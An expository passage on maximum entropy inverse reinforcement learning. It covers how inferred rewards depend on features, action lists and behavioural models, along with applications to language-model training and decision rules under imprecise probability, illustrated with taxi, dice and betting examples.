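Under some conditions, the weights that match the feature totals also make the recorded actions most probable. The log probability of a trip's actions is

Σ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ))

If transitions are deterministic, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁). The log-probability of a trip is the sum of Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) over its steps, so successive values of V cancel, leaving the total reward minus V(s₀). The average over the recorded trips is θ·f̄ − V(s₀), which is −g(θ), so maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising g. As with Jaynes's argument for the usual constraint rule, the comparison covers only rewards built from the chosen features.

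If transitions are random, Q includes the average of V over the possible next states, but the record contains only the state that occurred. The difference averages out over unlimited data but usually not in a finite record, so matching features and maximising likelihood can give different weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two methods are equivalent with unlimited data, and with finite data if the transitions are deterministic.

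For example, suppose that on each of ten evenings a taxi driver either goes home or waits at the station, where the chance of a fare is 1/2. The only feature is getting a fare. The driver waits on five evenings and gets four fares, an average of 0.4 per evening. A policy can match this average only by waiting 80% of the time, which requires a weight of 2.77 on fares. Maximum likelihood gives a weight of 0 because the driver waited half the time. The higher weight reflects the driver's good luck rather than a preference for fares. If the driver had waited six times and got six fares, no policy could have matched the average.

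Ziebart and colleagues point out in the 2010 paper that the constraint can be met by calculating the recorded and predicted features with the same transition probabilities. For the taxi driver, this means counting each wait as half a fare, which brings the weight back to 0. Without this correction, matching features is also less precise than maximum likelihood. If the driver's true weight is 0, it needs three times as many evenings to reach the same precision in a large sample.

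Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that maximum likelihood is generally not a convex problem when transitions are random, so a search can get stuck at weights that are only locally the best. Minimising g is always a convex problem for linear rewards. Nobody yet knows whether a practical algorithm can combine this convenience with the best possible precision.

They also show that with n recorded trips, the squared error in the weights, measured by its effect on behaviour, falls in proportion to 1/n. So does the excess relative entropy between the driver's trajectories and the predicted ones. Earlier bounds on the excess loss fell only as 1/√n, so reducing the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many trips instead of 10 times as many. If transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights.

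In that favourable case, the average excess relative entropy for a large sample is about d/2n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of trips. With 22 features, as in Pittsburgh, it would be about 0.11 after 100 trips and 0.011 after 1,000. If no weights can reproduce the driver's behaviour, the estimates still improve at a rate of 1/n, but they approach the best approximation that the features allow, and more trips can't remove the remaining error.

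The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of features, such as the output of a neural network. Gleave and Toyer note that the original justification from feature matching and maximum entropy no longer applies to such rewards, although they seem to work well in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps study with 110 million trips and 360 million parameters as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. They report that its route recommendations were 16–24% better.

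### What the observer must already know

The derivation used the transition probabilities without estimating them. A later version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), describes the method as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. For a driver, the unknown process is the policy, and the known one is how the roads and traffic respond.

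The driver must also know these probabilities, or at least act as if they did. Suppose a driver values the goal at 1 and a failed shortcut at −9, and believes that the shortcut fails one time in ten. The shortcut's Q is then 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, compared with 1 for the sure route, so the driver takes the shortcut about 27% of the time. An observer knows that the shortcut fails half the time and assumes that the driver knows this too. To get the same Q of 0, the observer has to infer that the driver values failure at −1. The observer's transition probabilities are correct and the fit is perfect, but the inferred penalty is a ninth of the real one.

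The driver may also have information that the observer lacks. If traffic reports lead drivers to avoid a road only when it is blocked, the record will include few trips from bad days and make the road look safer than it is. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts its treatment of inverse reinforcement learning by assuming that no such hidden factor exists. It then relaxes this assumption for observers who can supply a causal graph, which is also a form of prior knowledge.

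The method also makes an assumption about how consistently the agent chooses. If the policy is proportional to exp(βQ), a larger β means that the agent more reliably takes the better action. With one agent, doubling β and halving all the rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so setting β to 1 only fixes the units of the reward. When several agents share a reward but differ in skill, the values of β matter. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a standard approach that fixes each agent's β before fitting the reward, for example from a stated level of skill. If those levels are wrong, the fitted reward has to account for the differences in behaviour.

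### More than one agent

Other drivers are part of a driver's environment. If the observer knows how they behave, their policies contribute to the transition probabilities, and the same equations apply. But if the observer has to infer everyone's reward at once, the expected features depend on products of several unknown policies, and the problem is no longer convex. In their grid game, Ziebart and colleagues updated one agent at a time while holding the others fixed, and accepted that the result might not be the best.

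Two 2026 papers simplify the problem by assuming a particular kind of equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player favours actions with higher expected payoffs against the other's actual play, but sometimes takes worse ones. The log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is then proportional to the difference in their expected payoffs, so observed play provides information about the payoffs.

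In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) consider very large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's states rather than to particular individuals. They maximise causal entropy while requiring the policy to reproduce the long-run feature averages and keep the population's distribution unchanged. Fixing that distribution at its observed value also fixes the transition probabilities, and for linear rewards the problem of finding the weights becomes convex again.

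In simulations of spreading malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched those that generated the data. The theory assumes that every policy leads to stable long-run averages, whatever the starting state. It also assumes that the observer knows the population's distribution and the feature averages exactly, so its convergence guarantees don't cover the error from estimating them from a finite record.

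## What the inferred reward depends on: features, actions and the model of the agent

The inferred weight of −0.83 per toll depends on the observer's choices as well as the taxi driver's behavior. The observer chose to count tolls, listed the routes the driver could take, and assumed a link between the driver's rewards and actions. Changing any of these choices can change the weight, and even its sign, while the model still fits the recorded trips.

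### Features

Matching the driver's feature totals guarantees the driver's expected return only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Suppose routes with no tolls, one toll and two tolls are worth r₀, r₁ and r₂ to the driver. Alternating between the free route and the one-toll route returns (r₀ + r₁)/2 per trip on average. Taking the two-toll route every fourth trip and the free route otherwise returns (3r₀ + r₂)/4. Both policies average half a toll, but their returns are equal only if

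r₁ = (r₀ + r₂)/2

So the second toll has to matter exactly as much as the first. For a driver who hates stopping to find a card but doesn't mind a second toll, the three routes might be worth 0, −1 and −1. The first policy then returns −0.5, the second −0.25 and the maximum entropy policy −0.38, although all three match the record.

The observer could add a feature for trips with any toll, and a weighted sum of enough features can express any reward. In the extreme case, each action in each state has its own feature. Matching the feature totals then just copies how often the driver takes each action in each state, much as fixing every frequency did for the die.

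If the observer leaves out a feature that matters, the model may credit its effect to another feature that tends to occur with it. Suppose a toll costs the driver 1 and each minute saved is worth 0.2. A toll road that saves ten minutes is then worth 1 more than the free road, and the driver takes it 73% of the time. A toll road that saves no time is worth 1 less, and the driver takes it 27% of the time. Here is what an observer who counts only tolls would infer:

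| Toll roads in the record | Share of trips on toll roads | Inferred weight on a toll |
|---|---|---|
| All save ten minutes | .73 | +1 |
| Half save ten minutes, half save nothing | .50 | 0 |
| None save time | .27 | −1 |

In the first row, the observer concludes that the driver enjoys paying tolls. If the city then puts a toll on a road that saves no time, the observer predicts that the driver will take it 73% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. More trips of the same kind would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

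Recording travel time doesn't separate the two weights in the first row, because every toll there comes with ten saved minutes. Any weights fit equally well if the rewards for ten saved minutes and one toll add up to 1. The second row varies enough to recover both weights.

### Listing an action more than once

Suppose an observer lists action a as k separate actions that have the same value Q(a). Under the soft policy, the total probability of the copies is

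k exp(Q(a)) / (k exp(Q(a)) + Σ exp(Q(b)))

where the sum covers the other actions. Since k exp(Q(a)) equals exp(Q(a) + log k), this is exactly the probability that a single action worth Q(a) + log k would have. The value of the state, V(s), changes in the same way, so the duplicates also make earlier actions that lead to this state more likely.

The effect is reversed in inference, where listing an action several times lowers its inferred value. If a driver uses a motorway and a side road equally often, the two have equal value. An observer who lists the motorway's three lanes as three actions will infer that the motorway is worth log 3, or 1.10, less than the side road. The number of copies has the same role as the number of cases per face in Seidenfeld's die. An observer who does not weight the actions in effect gives each listed action the same weight.

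Economists know this as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A commuter who values a car and a blue bus equally takes each half the time. If the company adds a red bus that differs only in color, the model gives each option a probability of 1/3, so the commuter makes a third fewer trips by car. In the economists' account, this happens because the formula assumes that the hidden influences on each option are independent, when whatever makes one bus attractive on a given day also makes the other attractive.

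Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this on people in *LESS is More*. In a browser study, participants chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. Other participants saw two more good paths on the right, similar to the first. The exponential model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did, as if the three paths on the right counted as about 1.3 options. This group had only 37 people, but the difference from the predicted 23% was statistically significant.

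Bobu's team proposed dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. This gave a closer prediction, 47.5%. They also point out that the ordinary model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible paths and too much from an unusual one. In simulations, each model inferred rewards better when it had also generated the behaviour, so the correction helps only if people do group similar options.

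The list of actions can also depend on how programmers do the computation. A robot arm has endless possible movements, so they estimate Z from a sample. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with different samples, using demonstrations from 12 people who showed an arm how to carry a mug of coffee. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, their method gave more consistent answers than the ordinary model from single demonstrations with samples of up to 100 movements, but not with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary model was more consistent.

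Listing an action that wasn't available can be worse than listing one twice. If the model of a driver's choices includes a fast road that was closed, a driver who took the slow road will seem to dislike speed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about the available choices were sometimes catastrophic.

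### Near-duplicate answers

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the usual model gives the first a probability of exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) of being chosen, which is the exponential form with two actions. Each comparison includes only two answers, so a duplicate can't lower the others' probabilities the way the second bus does. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-duplicates can still change the learned reward substantially.

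The problem arises when a single reward has to fit people who disagree. The fitted reward ranks answers by their average win rate against the rest of the dataset, so it depends on which other answers the dataset contains. Suppose 100 people compare descriptions of Paris that focus on art, romance or food. Forty prefer art, then romance, then food. Thirty-five prefer romance, then food, then art, and the other 25 prefer food, then art, then romance.

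| Average win rate | Art | Romance | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers | .525 | .550 | .425 |
| With a near-copy of the romance answer | .567 | .533 | .367 |

Adding a second romantic answer moves romance out of first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because it gives art another comparison, which it wins 65% of the time.

Procaccia and colleagues saw a similar switch in an experiment in which the language model GPT-4o-mini both wrote descriptions of Paris and acted as the annotators. After they added near-duplicate descriptions, the topic with the highest learned reward changed from romance to art. When they weighted each description by the share of all possible descriptions closer to it than to any other in the dataset, the duplicates had little effect.

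For example, if the possible answers fill a square and the dataset contains three of its corners, the weights are .375, .25 and .375. Adding a copy close to the third corner changes the first two weights only slightly, to .34 and .24, and the third answer and its copy share the rest. The method therefore requires the user to choose a space of possible answers and a way to measure distance in it, which together amount to a reference measure.

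The experiment shows that duplicates can do harm, but not how often this happens in practice. The theory also assumes many comparisons between every pair of answers, whereas a real dataset may use each answer only once. Weighting cannot fully resolve disagreement between people, either. The same paper proves that no method can always recover the average of two annotators' rewards from their pooled choices, even with unlimited comparisons.

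### Mistakes that are random and cheap

The derivation of the policy used entropy only to choose between policies that matched the feature totals. When an observer interprets the multipliers as preferences, the entropy term becomes an assumption that the agent makes mistakes at random and makes larger ones less often. If one of two actions is worth d more than the other, the agent takes the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(d)). This is .27 when d is 1, .05 when d is 3 and below .001 when d is 7.

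People also make mistakes that are neither random nor minor. Suppose a driver misremembers a junction and takes the long way home nine times out of ten. An observer using the model would infer that the long way is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more to the driver than the short way. Again, more data would only make the observer surer of this.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in the behavioural model are harmless. An error is harmless if an observer who uses the mistaken model, with unlimited data, always infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate consider two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter requires them to rank all policies in the same order by expected return.

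The theorem for maximum causal entropy uses the stricter standard. Suppose the agent maximises its reward plus α times its causal entropy. The observer can be wrong about α, but any other error in the model will lead to a wrong ranking of policies for at least some rewards. The proof has four steps:

1. The observer chooses an inferred reward R′ for which the model predicts the observed policy. For this to be safe, R′ must rank policies as the true reward R does, whatever R is.
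2. Only three kinds of change preserve the ranking. One can multiply the reward by a positive number. One can use potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for some function Φ of the state, as with the bonus for entering the city centre and the equal charge for leaving it. Or one can move reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward.
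3. Potential shaping and moving reward between next states have no effect on the maximum causal entropy policy. The observed policy must therefore be the one the model predicts for some positive multiple of R.
4. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by c. So the agent must follow the model with some value of α.

A small error in the model of the agent can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that, of the three routes, the two that share their first road are each worth 0.3 more than the separate route. A driver who follows the action-by-action model ignores the fork and compares only the best routes, so he takes the shared road 57% of the time. An observer who assumes maximum causal entropy expects the driver to value the fork at an extra 0.693. From the 57%, the observer therefore infers that the separate route is worth 0.39 more than either of the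 others.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer only needs to find the optimal policies, the action-by-action model, usually called Boltzmann rationality, works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally but takes the optimal ones most often. Maximum causal entropy doesn't have this property, because its most probable action may not be optimal. Under the stricter standard, Boltzmann rationality also works only if its sole error is a wrong value for its randomness parameter. Limiting the rewards to weighted sums of known features barely changes these results.

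### How large the errors can be

An inferred reward that misranks two nearly equal policies fails the strict test, though the error may do little harm. To measure how serious an error is, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define a distance between rewards. They first remove differences due to potential shaping or to moving reward between next states. They then scale both rewards to the same size and take half the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites.

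Even a tiny change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1, because it can reverse the inferred preference. For example, a driver who takes the left road 50.05% of the time values it 0.002 more than the right road, while one who takes it 49.95% of the time values it 0.002 less.

This often matters little, because a driver who hardly cares which road they take is barely worse off if the wrong one is chosen for them. But a clumsy driver with strong preferences may also choose almost at random, and the wrong road would leave that driver much worse off. The observed choices don't distinguish the two cases.

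A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause a large error. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is offered a deal in which it gains 900 now and loses 1,000 one step later. The deal is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent accepts it half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 might explain this with rewards of 950 and −1,000. Anyone who plans with those rewards and the true discount factor will value the deal at 50 and almost always accept it. A smaller error in the discount factor has the same effect if the rewards are larger. If the agent gains 90,000 and then loses 100,000, and the observer assumes 0.901, the inferred rewards overvalue the deal by 100.

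The proof generalises this example. The observer can add a very large deal of this kind to the inferred reward, or subtract one, without changing the behaviour the model predicts. Under the true discount factor, the two rewards rank policies in nearly opposite ways, so the distance between them is close to 1. The true reward therefore can't be much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate conclude that no discount factor except the true one can guarantee an error below 0.5. They prove the same for the transition probabilities. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that slightly wrong values would give a similar ranking of policies.

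These are worst cases. An observer who prefers small rewards wouldn't add an enormous deal without a reason, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards, or asking for a probabilistic guarantee, might make the results less severe. But the restricted set has to include the true reward, and real people do take out large loans.

### Separating preferences from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why behaviour alone isn't enough to infer both a person's reward and the behavioural model. The paper describes a person by a reward and a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. For every reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

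The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but this also fails. Consider a driver who avoids tolls. Three very simple explanations fit perfectly:

- The driver wants nothing and just follows this policy.
- The driver gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes, and maximises it.
- The driver gets a reward of −1 for following the policy, and minimises the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account, which mixes good sense with particular biases, would be more complex than these. They also show that any such account has an opposite of about the same complexity, in which the driver loves tolls but avoids them through bad planning. Watching the driver in other cities may not help, since the opposite account makes the same predictions there.

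Simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations. One could design a language that favours the realistic account, but that would assume the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that can't be derived from observation. People routinely make such assumptions about each other and often agree on who is being irrational. Maximum causal entropy is also such an assumption, since it fixes the planner before anyone looks at the data.

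### What the model is still good for

An observer has to assume something about the agent's mistakes, and assuming they are random has practical advantages. Gleave and Toyer point out that the model gives every possible demonstration some probability, so one mistake doesn't rule out every useful reward.

The criticisms also matter less if the aim is prediction. The Pittsburgh study predicted routes well without anyone knowing what the drivers wanted. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation from finding out what someone prefers, which is their concern. In imitation, a wrong reward is fine if the imitation is good. Predictions about new circumstances fall between the two, because they depend on whether the inferred reward still applies.

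Even if the behavioural model is exactly right, behaviour in one environment doesn't determine the reward. With α = 1, rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The policy fixes the first term, but V can be any function of the state. In an environment with 100 states and four actions in each, the reward consists of 400 numbers, and the policy leaves 100 of them free. If V is 0 everywhere, the reward is log π(a|s). This reward fits the policy perfectly but doesn't explain it, because it values each action only by how often the agent takes it.

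*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in econometrics and Cao and colleagues (2021) in machine learning. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends it to general state and action spaces. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* that entropy gives each reward a unique policy, but more than one reward can still lead to the same policy.

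Getting a single reward therefore requires a further criterion. Belomestny and colleagues use least squares and describe the result as one representative of all the compatible rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for rewards that are sparse or have a simple matrix structure. A short list of features can also single out one reward, because it excludes most choices of V, but that reward then depends partly on which features are on the list.

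Changing the environment can supply real information instead. In RiskyPath, an agent that avoids the shortcut reveals only the shortcut's average value of −49.5. If the reward can depend on the route, success and disaster could be worth 1 and −100, or both could be worth −49.5. If someone repairs the shortcut so that it always succeeds, the agent's next choice will show which of these is right. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that combining environments can reduce the ambiguity, and experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate behavioural models reduced the error. Gleave and Toyer recommend asking people to compare outcomes, which requires more effort from them but can cover situations missing from the record.

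Researchers still describe the rule as nearly free of assumptions. Alkır and colleagues, for example, say that choosing the policy with the highest causal entropy means choosing "the least biased explanation of the data". This is defensible for policies once the features, actions and transition probabilities are fixed, but it doesn't extend to the agent's preferences, because the same data fit many rewards, including opposite ones if the agent might plan badly.

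### Language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys the uses of inverse reinforcement learning in training language models. One use is to infer the objective a trained model has learned. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They tried to recover this reward by comparing the models' outputs before and after training. They could check the result because they knew the true reward, which is rarely possible with people.

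One method infers a reward that is a weighted sum of features taken from a fixed language model. It gives extra weight to pairs of outputs that the current reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate, and requires the new reward to separate those pairs more clearly. This method recovered the true reward better than standard maximum margin and maximum entropy methods did. Training a new model on the recovered reward reduced toxicity almost as much as training on the true reward.

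Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra requirements leave fewer possible rewards, but the experiments are a better reason to trust the method, at least for toxicity. The proof is weaker evidence because, if a reward already ranks a pair correctly, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number will meet any required gap without changing how it ranks outputs.

Another use is to reward the separate steps of a model's reasoning. *rePIRL* (2026) learns such rewards from expert solutions. Z is a sum over every possible text, which is impossible to compute, so *rePIRL* estimates it from solutions written by the model being trained.

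Behaviour does not determine the reward for each step of a solution. Each step adds text to the existing text, so the transitions are deterministic. Without discounting, the values V cancel between one step and the next, so the policy fixes the total reward of each complete solution, up to a constant shared by all solutions to the same problem, but not how that total is divided among the steps. For example, if every solution that begins with a certain step gains 3 for that step and loses 3 for the next, the policy stays the same. This ambiguity is harmless if the rewards are only used to train a model on the same problems, but it matters if someone uses them to find the step where an argument went wrong.

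*LC-ERD* (2026) treats the scores that a language model gives to possible next words as evidence of an underlying reward, and describes the recovered reward as unique "under the MaxEnt assumption". The uniqueness comes from also choosing the smallest reward that fits. Adding the same number to all the scores at one point in a text leaves the word probabilities unchanged, so training on text can't determine that number. A different rule for choosing that number would give different step rewards for the same language model.

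## Acting on a maximum entropy distribution

Grünwald advises treating the maximum entropy distribution as a strategy for a particular game. Because a good strategy for one game can work poorly in another, he sorts uses of the distribution into four grades. In each case, the user wants to estimate the expected value of some quantity, perhaps after learning something about the outcome.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
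|---|---|---|
| Correct | The estimate is right under every distribution that meets the constraints | The average number of spots on the bottom face of Jaynes's die |
| Calibrated | The estimate may be wrong for the case at hand, but it is right on average over a wider group of cases | The chance of rain on the day of a rail strike |
| Well-defined | Every reference measure the user considers possible gives the same estimate | The chance of a six, for someone sure that the faces deserve equal weight |
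| Ill-defined | Different reference measures give different estimates | The chance of a six, for someone with no preferred weights |

A correct estimate is also calibrated, and a calibrated one is also well-defined. But a well-defined estimate can still be far from the truth.

Grünwald proves that an estimate of a quantity's expected value is certain to be correct if the quantity is affine in the constrained features, meaning that it is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each feature. Otherwise, at least two of the distributions that meet the constraints give it different expected values. Suppose a casino charges 40 to toss Jaynes's die and pays 10 per spot. The player's expected profit is 10 × 4.5 − 40 = 5 for any die that averages 4.5 spots. If the casino pays only for a six, the expected profit depends on the die, because the chance of a six could be anything from 0 to .7.

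Most correct estimates, such as the one for the die's bottom face, don't require maximizing entropy. One exception is the forecaster's own log loss, which is affine in the constrained features, so its expected value was 1.614 for every possible die. Further information that rules out outcomes can make more estimates correct. For example, if a three-sided die averages 2, ones and threes must be equally likely, so after learning that a toss wasn't a two, the probabilities of a one and a three must each be 1/2.

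Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the right probability for each day's particular conditions.

The traveller from the first section gave rain a probability of .3 and a rail strike .5. With equal starting weights, maximum entropy makes them independent, so the probability of rain on a strike day is also .3, although the true figure could be anything from 0 to .6. Suppose that every day the traveller can buy a ticket that costs 0.25 and pays 1 if it rains. The expected profit is 0.05 a day, whatever the connection between rain and strikes. But if the tickets are sold only on strike days, and it never rains on those days, the traveller could lose 0.25 every time. In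 Grünwald's terms, the distribution is safe for the first kind of bet but not for the second.

A traveller who keeps the whole range of joint distributions avoids this mistake but has a different problem, called dilation. Before any news about the strike, the probability of rain is exactly .3. Once the traveller learns whether there is a strike, the probability could be anything from 0 to .6 either way, so the news always makes the traveller less certain about rain. Grünwald proposes ignoring the strike when the bet doesn't depend on it.

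Calibration alone is a low standard. As Grünwald notes, a forecaster in the Netherlands who announces a 50% chance of rain every day is roughly calibrated but not very useful. Grünwald would like every statistical analysis to include a statement of which inferences are safe, but concedes that the theory is still too complicated for that.

### Betting on every face

For repeated betting, the maximum entropy distribution is the best worst-case strategy. In the game described earlier, a winning bet on Jaynes's die returns six times the stake. A gambler who believed the maximum entropy probabilities and played only once would maximize the expected return by staking everything on a six, which returns an average of 6 × .347 = 2.08 times the stake. Repeating that bet is ruinous, because the gambler loses everything the first time any other face comes up. Even if the probabilities are right, the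 chance of having anything left after ten rounds is about 1 in 40,000.

A gambler who splits the money among all the faces multiplies it each round by six times the share on the winning face. The logarithm of the capital is a sum with one term per round, so by the law of large numbers its average growth per round converges to the expected logarithm of that multiplier. In a long game, the gambler with the higher expected logarithm is practically certain to end up far richer than the other. Log loss is therefore the right measure here, and the minimax theorem for log loss applies.

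Suppose a gambler can buy tickets on each face of a three-sided die numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if its face comes up, and the gambler knows only that the die averages 2. Maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/3, and splitting the money equally multiplies it by 1.11 every round, whichever face comes up. A gambler who instead bets half the money on 2 and a quarter on each of the other faces loses about 17% a round if 2 never comes up. Betting a fifth on 2 loses a third of the money each round if the die always shows 2.

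### A single ticket

Now suppose that only the ticket on "2" is for sale, and only for one toss. The maximum entropy probability is 1/3, so the expected profit is 0.333 − 0.30 = 0.033, and someone who treats the distribution as true would buy the ticket. But the payoffs for the three faces are 0, 1 and 0, and these are not an affine function of the number of spots. As with the novelty-shop die, the probability of a two can be anything from 0 to 1, so the expected profit can be anything from −0.30 to 0.70.

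An alternative, called imprecise probability, is to keep the whole set of distributions and apply a decision rule to it. Worst-case choice selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Declining has an expected value of 0 under every distribution, while buying could have an expected value of −0.30, so declining is the worst-case choice. E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. Buying is best if the probability of a two is above .30 and declining if it is below, so E-admissibility permits both.

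Declining is most justified if the seller knows the die's probabilities. Such a seller would charge 0.30 only if the probability of a two was below 0.30, so buyers who relied on 1/3 would lose money. Choosing by the worst case protects the buyer without requiring a guess about the seller's motives.

But worst-case choice is extremely cautious, since it rejects the ticket even at a price of 0.01. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* uses a coin example to show that it can also lead to odd choices. In a version for this die, you choose between two free tickets. The first pays 1 if the next toss is a two. The second pays 0.01 for certain, plus 1 if the next ten tosses are all twos. Worst-case choice selects the second, because its lowest value is 0.01 instead of 0. Yet if twos come up half the time, the first ticket is worth 0.50 and the second about 0.011.

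E-admissibility leaves the buyer free to use evidence that the constraint omits, and it doesn't treat the least favourable die as the real one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's view that declining to settle on a number may reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" about the evidence. The rule can be criticised for not telling the buyer what to do, and according to the encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the philosopher Jon Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. The encyclopedia's reply is that the approach is partly meant to represent options as incomparable.

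Some reasonable beliefs would justify buying. For the novelty-shop die with an average of 2, the probability of a two under the Bayesian models in the earlier table ranged from .336 to .500, always above the price. But those figures come from beliefs about dice, and a buyer should give them less weight if the seller examined the die before setting the price.

The rules differ further when the buyer is offered a second ticket, which also costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the toss is not a two. The buyer can have at most one of the tickets.

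| Rule | Only the ticket on "2" | One of the two tickets, or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value under maximum entropy | Buy | Buy "not 2" |
| Best worst case | Decline | Decline |
| E-admissibility | Buy or decline | Buy either ticket |
| E-admissibility, then best worst case | Decline | Buy either ticket |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Buy | Decline |

Whatever the probability of a two, at least one of the tickets has an expected profit of 0.20 or more, so E-admissibility no longer permits declining both. Bradley counts this as a possible fault, because declining was acceptable when the buyer considered either ticket alone. The fourth rule, Levi's own, rejects the ticket on "2" when it is offered alone but permits it once the other ticket is also available, which is harder to defend.

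The choice under the regret rule also changes. With one ticket, buying risks a loss of 0.30, while declining risks missing a gain of 0.70. With two tickets, buying the wrong one could be 1.00 worse than buying the right one.

If the buyer can have both tickets, they cost 0.60 together and pay 1 for certain. Someone who judges each ticket separately by its worst case will refuse both and give up a sure profit of 0.40. The philosopher Adam Elga used a similar pair of bets, offered one after the other, to argue against imprecise probabilities. The encyclopedia reports a dispute over whether a good rule must forbid refusing both. A buyer who knows that both offers are coming can secure the profit by evaluating them together.

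Bradley concludes that no rule is entirely satisfactory. The one firm requirement is never to choose an option that does worse than some alternative under every distribution in the set. Buying the single ticket and declining it both meet this requirement, since neither is worse than the other under every distribution.

### A different entropy for each loss

The minimax argument for maximum entropy also supports declining. If a two has probability p, the expected loss is 0.30 − p from buying the ticket and 0 from declining. Under Grünwald and Dawid's definition, the entropy of this decision is the smaller of these two losses. Its maximum is 0, which it reaches at every p up to 0.30. The distribution that maximises Shannon entropy gives p = 1/3, where the entropy of this decision is −0.033, below its maximum.

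The contrast with log loss is sharper when a player guesses a face and loses 1 for a wrong guess. Suppose the three-sided die averages 2.25. A player who knows the distribution guesses the most probable face, so the entropy for this game is 1 minus the highest probability.

| What the player maximises | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's entropy, for log loss | .216 | .318 | .466 |
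| 1 minus the highest probability, for guessing | .167 | .417 | .417 |

A player who relies on the first row always guesses three. But the die could show two 75% of the time and three 25% of the time, and the player would then be right only 25% of the time. A player who guesses three with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3 is right 41.7% of the time on average, whichever die is in use. No strategy can guarantee more, because no guess is right more than 41.7% of the time against the die in the second row.

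Against the die in the second row, always guessing three does as well as the mixture but lacks its guarantee. Grünwald and Dawid warn that in such games finding the maximum entropy distribution isn't enough, and one must also choose carefully among the actions that are best against it.

The choice of loss can even determine whether a forecast should rule out an outcome. If the die averages 2.75, the minimax forecast for log loss assigns probability .038 to rolling a one. For the Brier score, it is (0, .25, .75), which rules out a one even though ones could make up an eighth of the tosses. Under log loss, that forecast would incur an infinite penalty if a one came up.

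### Entropy as a bonus for acting unpredictably

The player who mixes guesses does so to hedge against an unknown die. Engineers who train robots and other agents also encourage random actions, but they do it by adding entropy to the reward. With a known reward r, the agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)))]

where H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy in state s and α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is the soft policy from reward inference, with Q divided by α. In the earlier example with Q values of 3 and 1, raising α from 1 to 10 lowers the probability of the better action from 88% to 55%.

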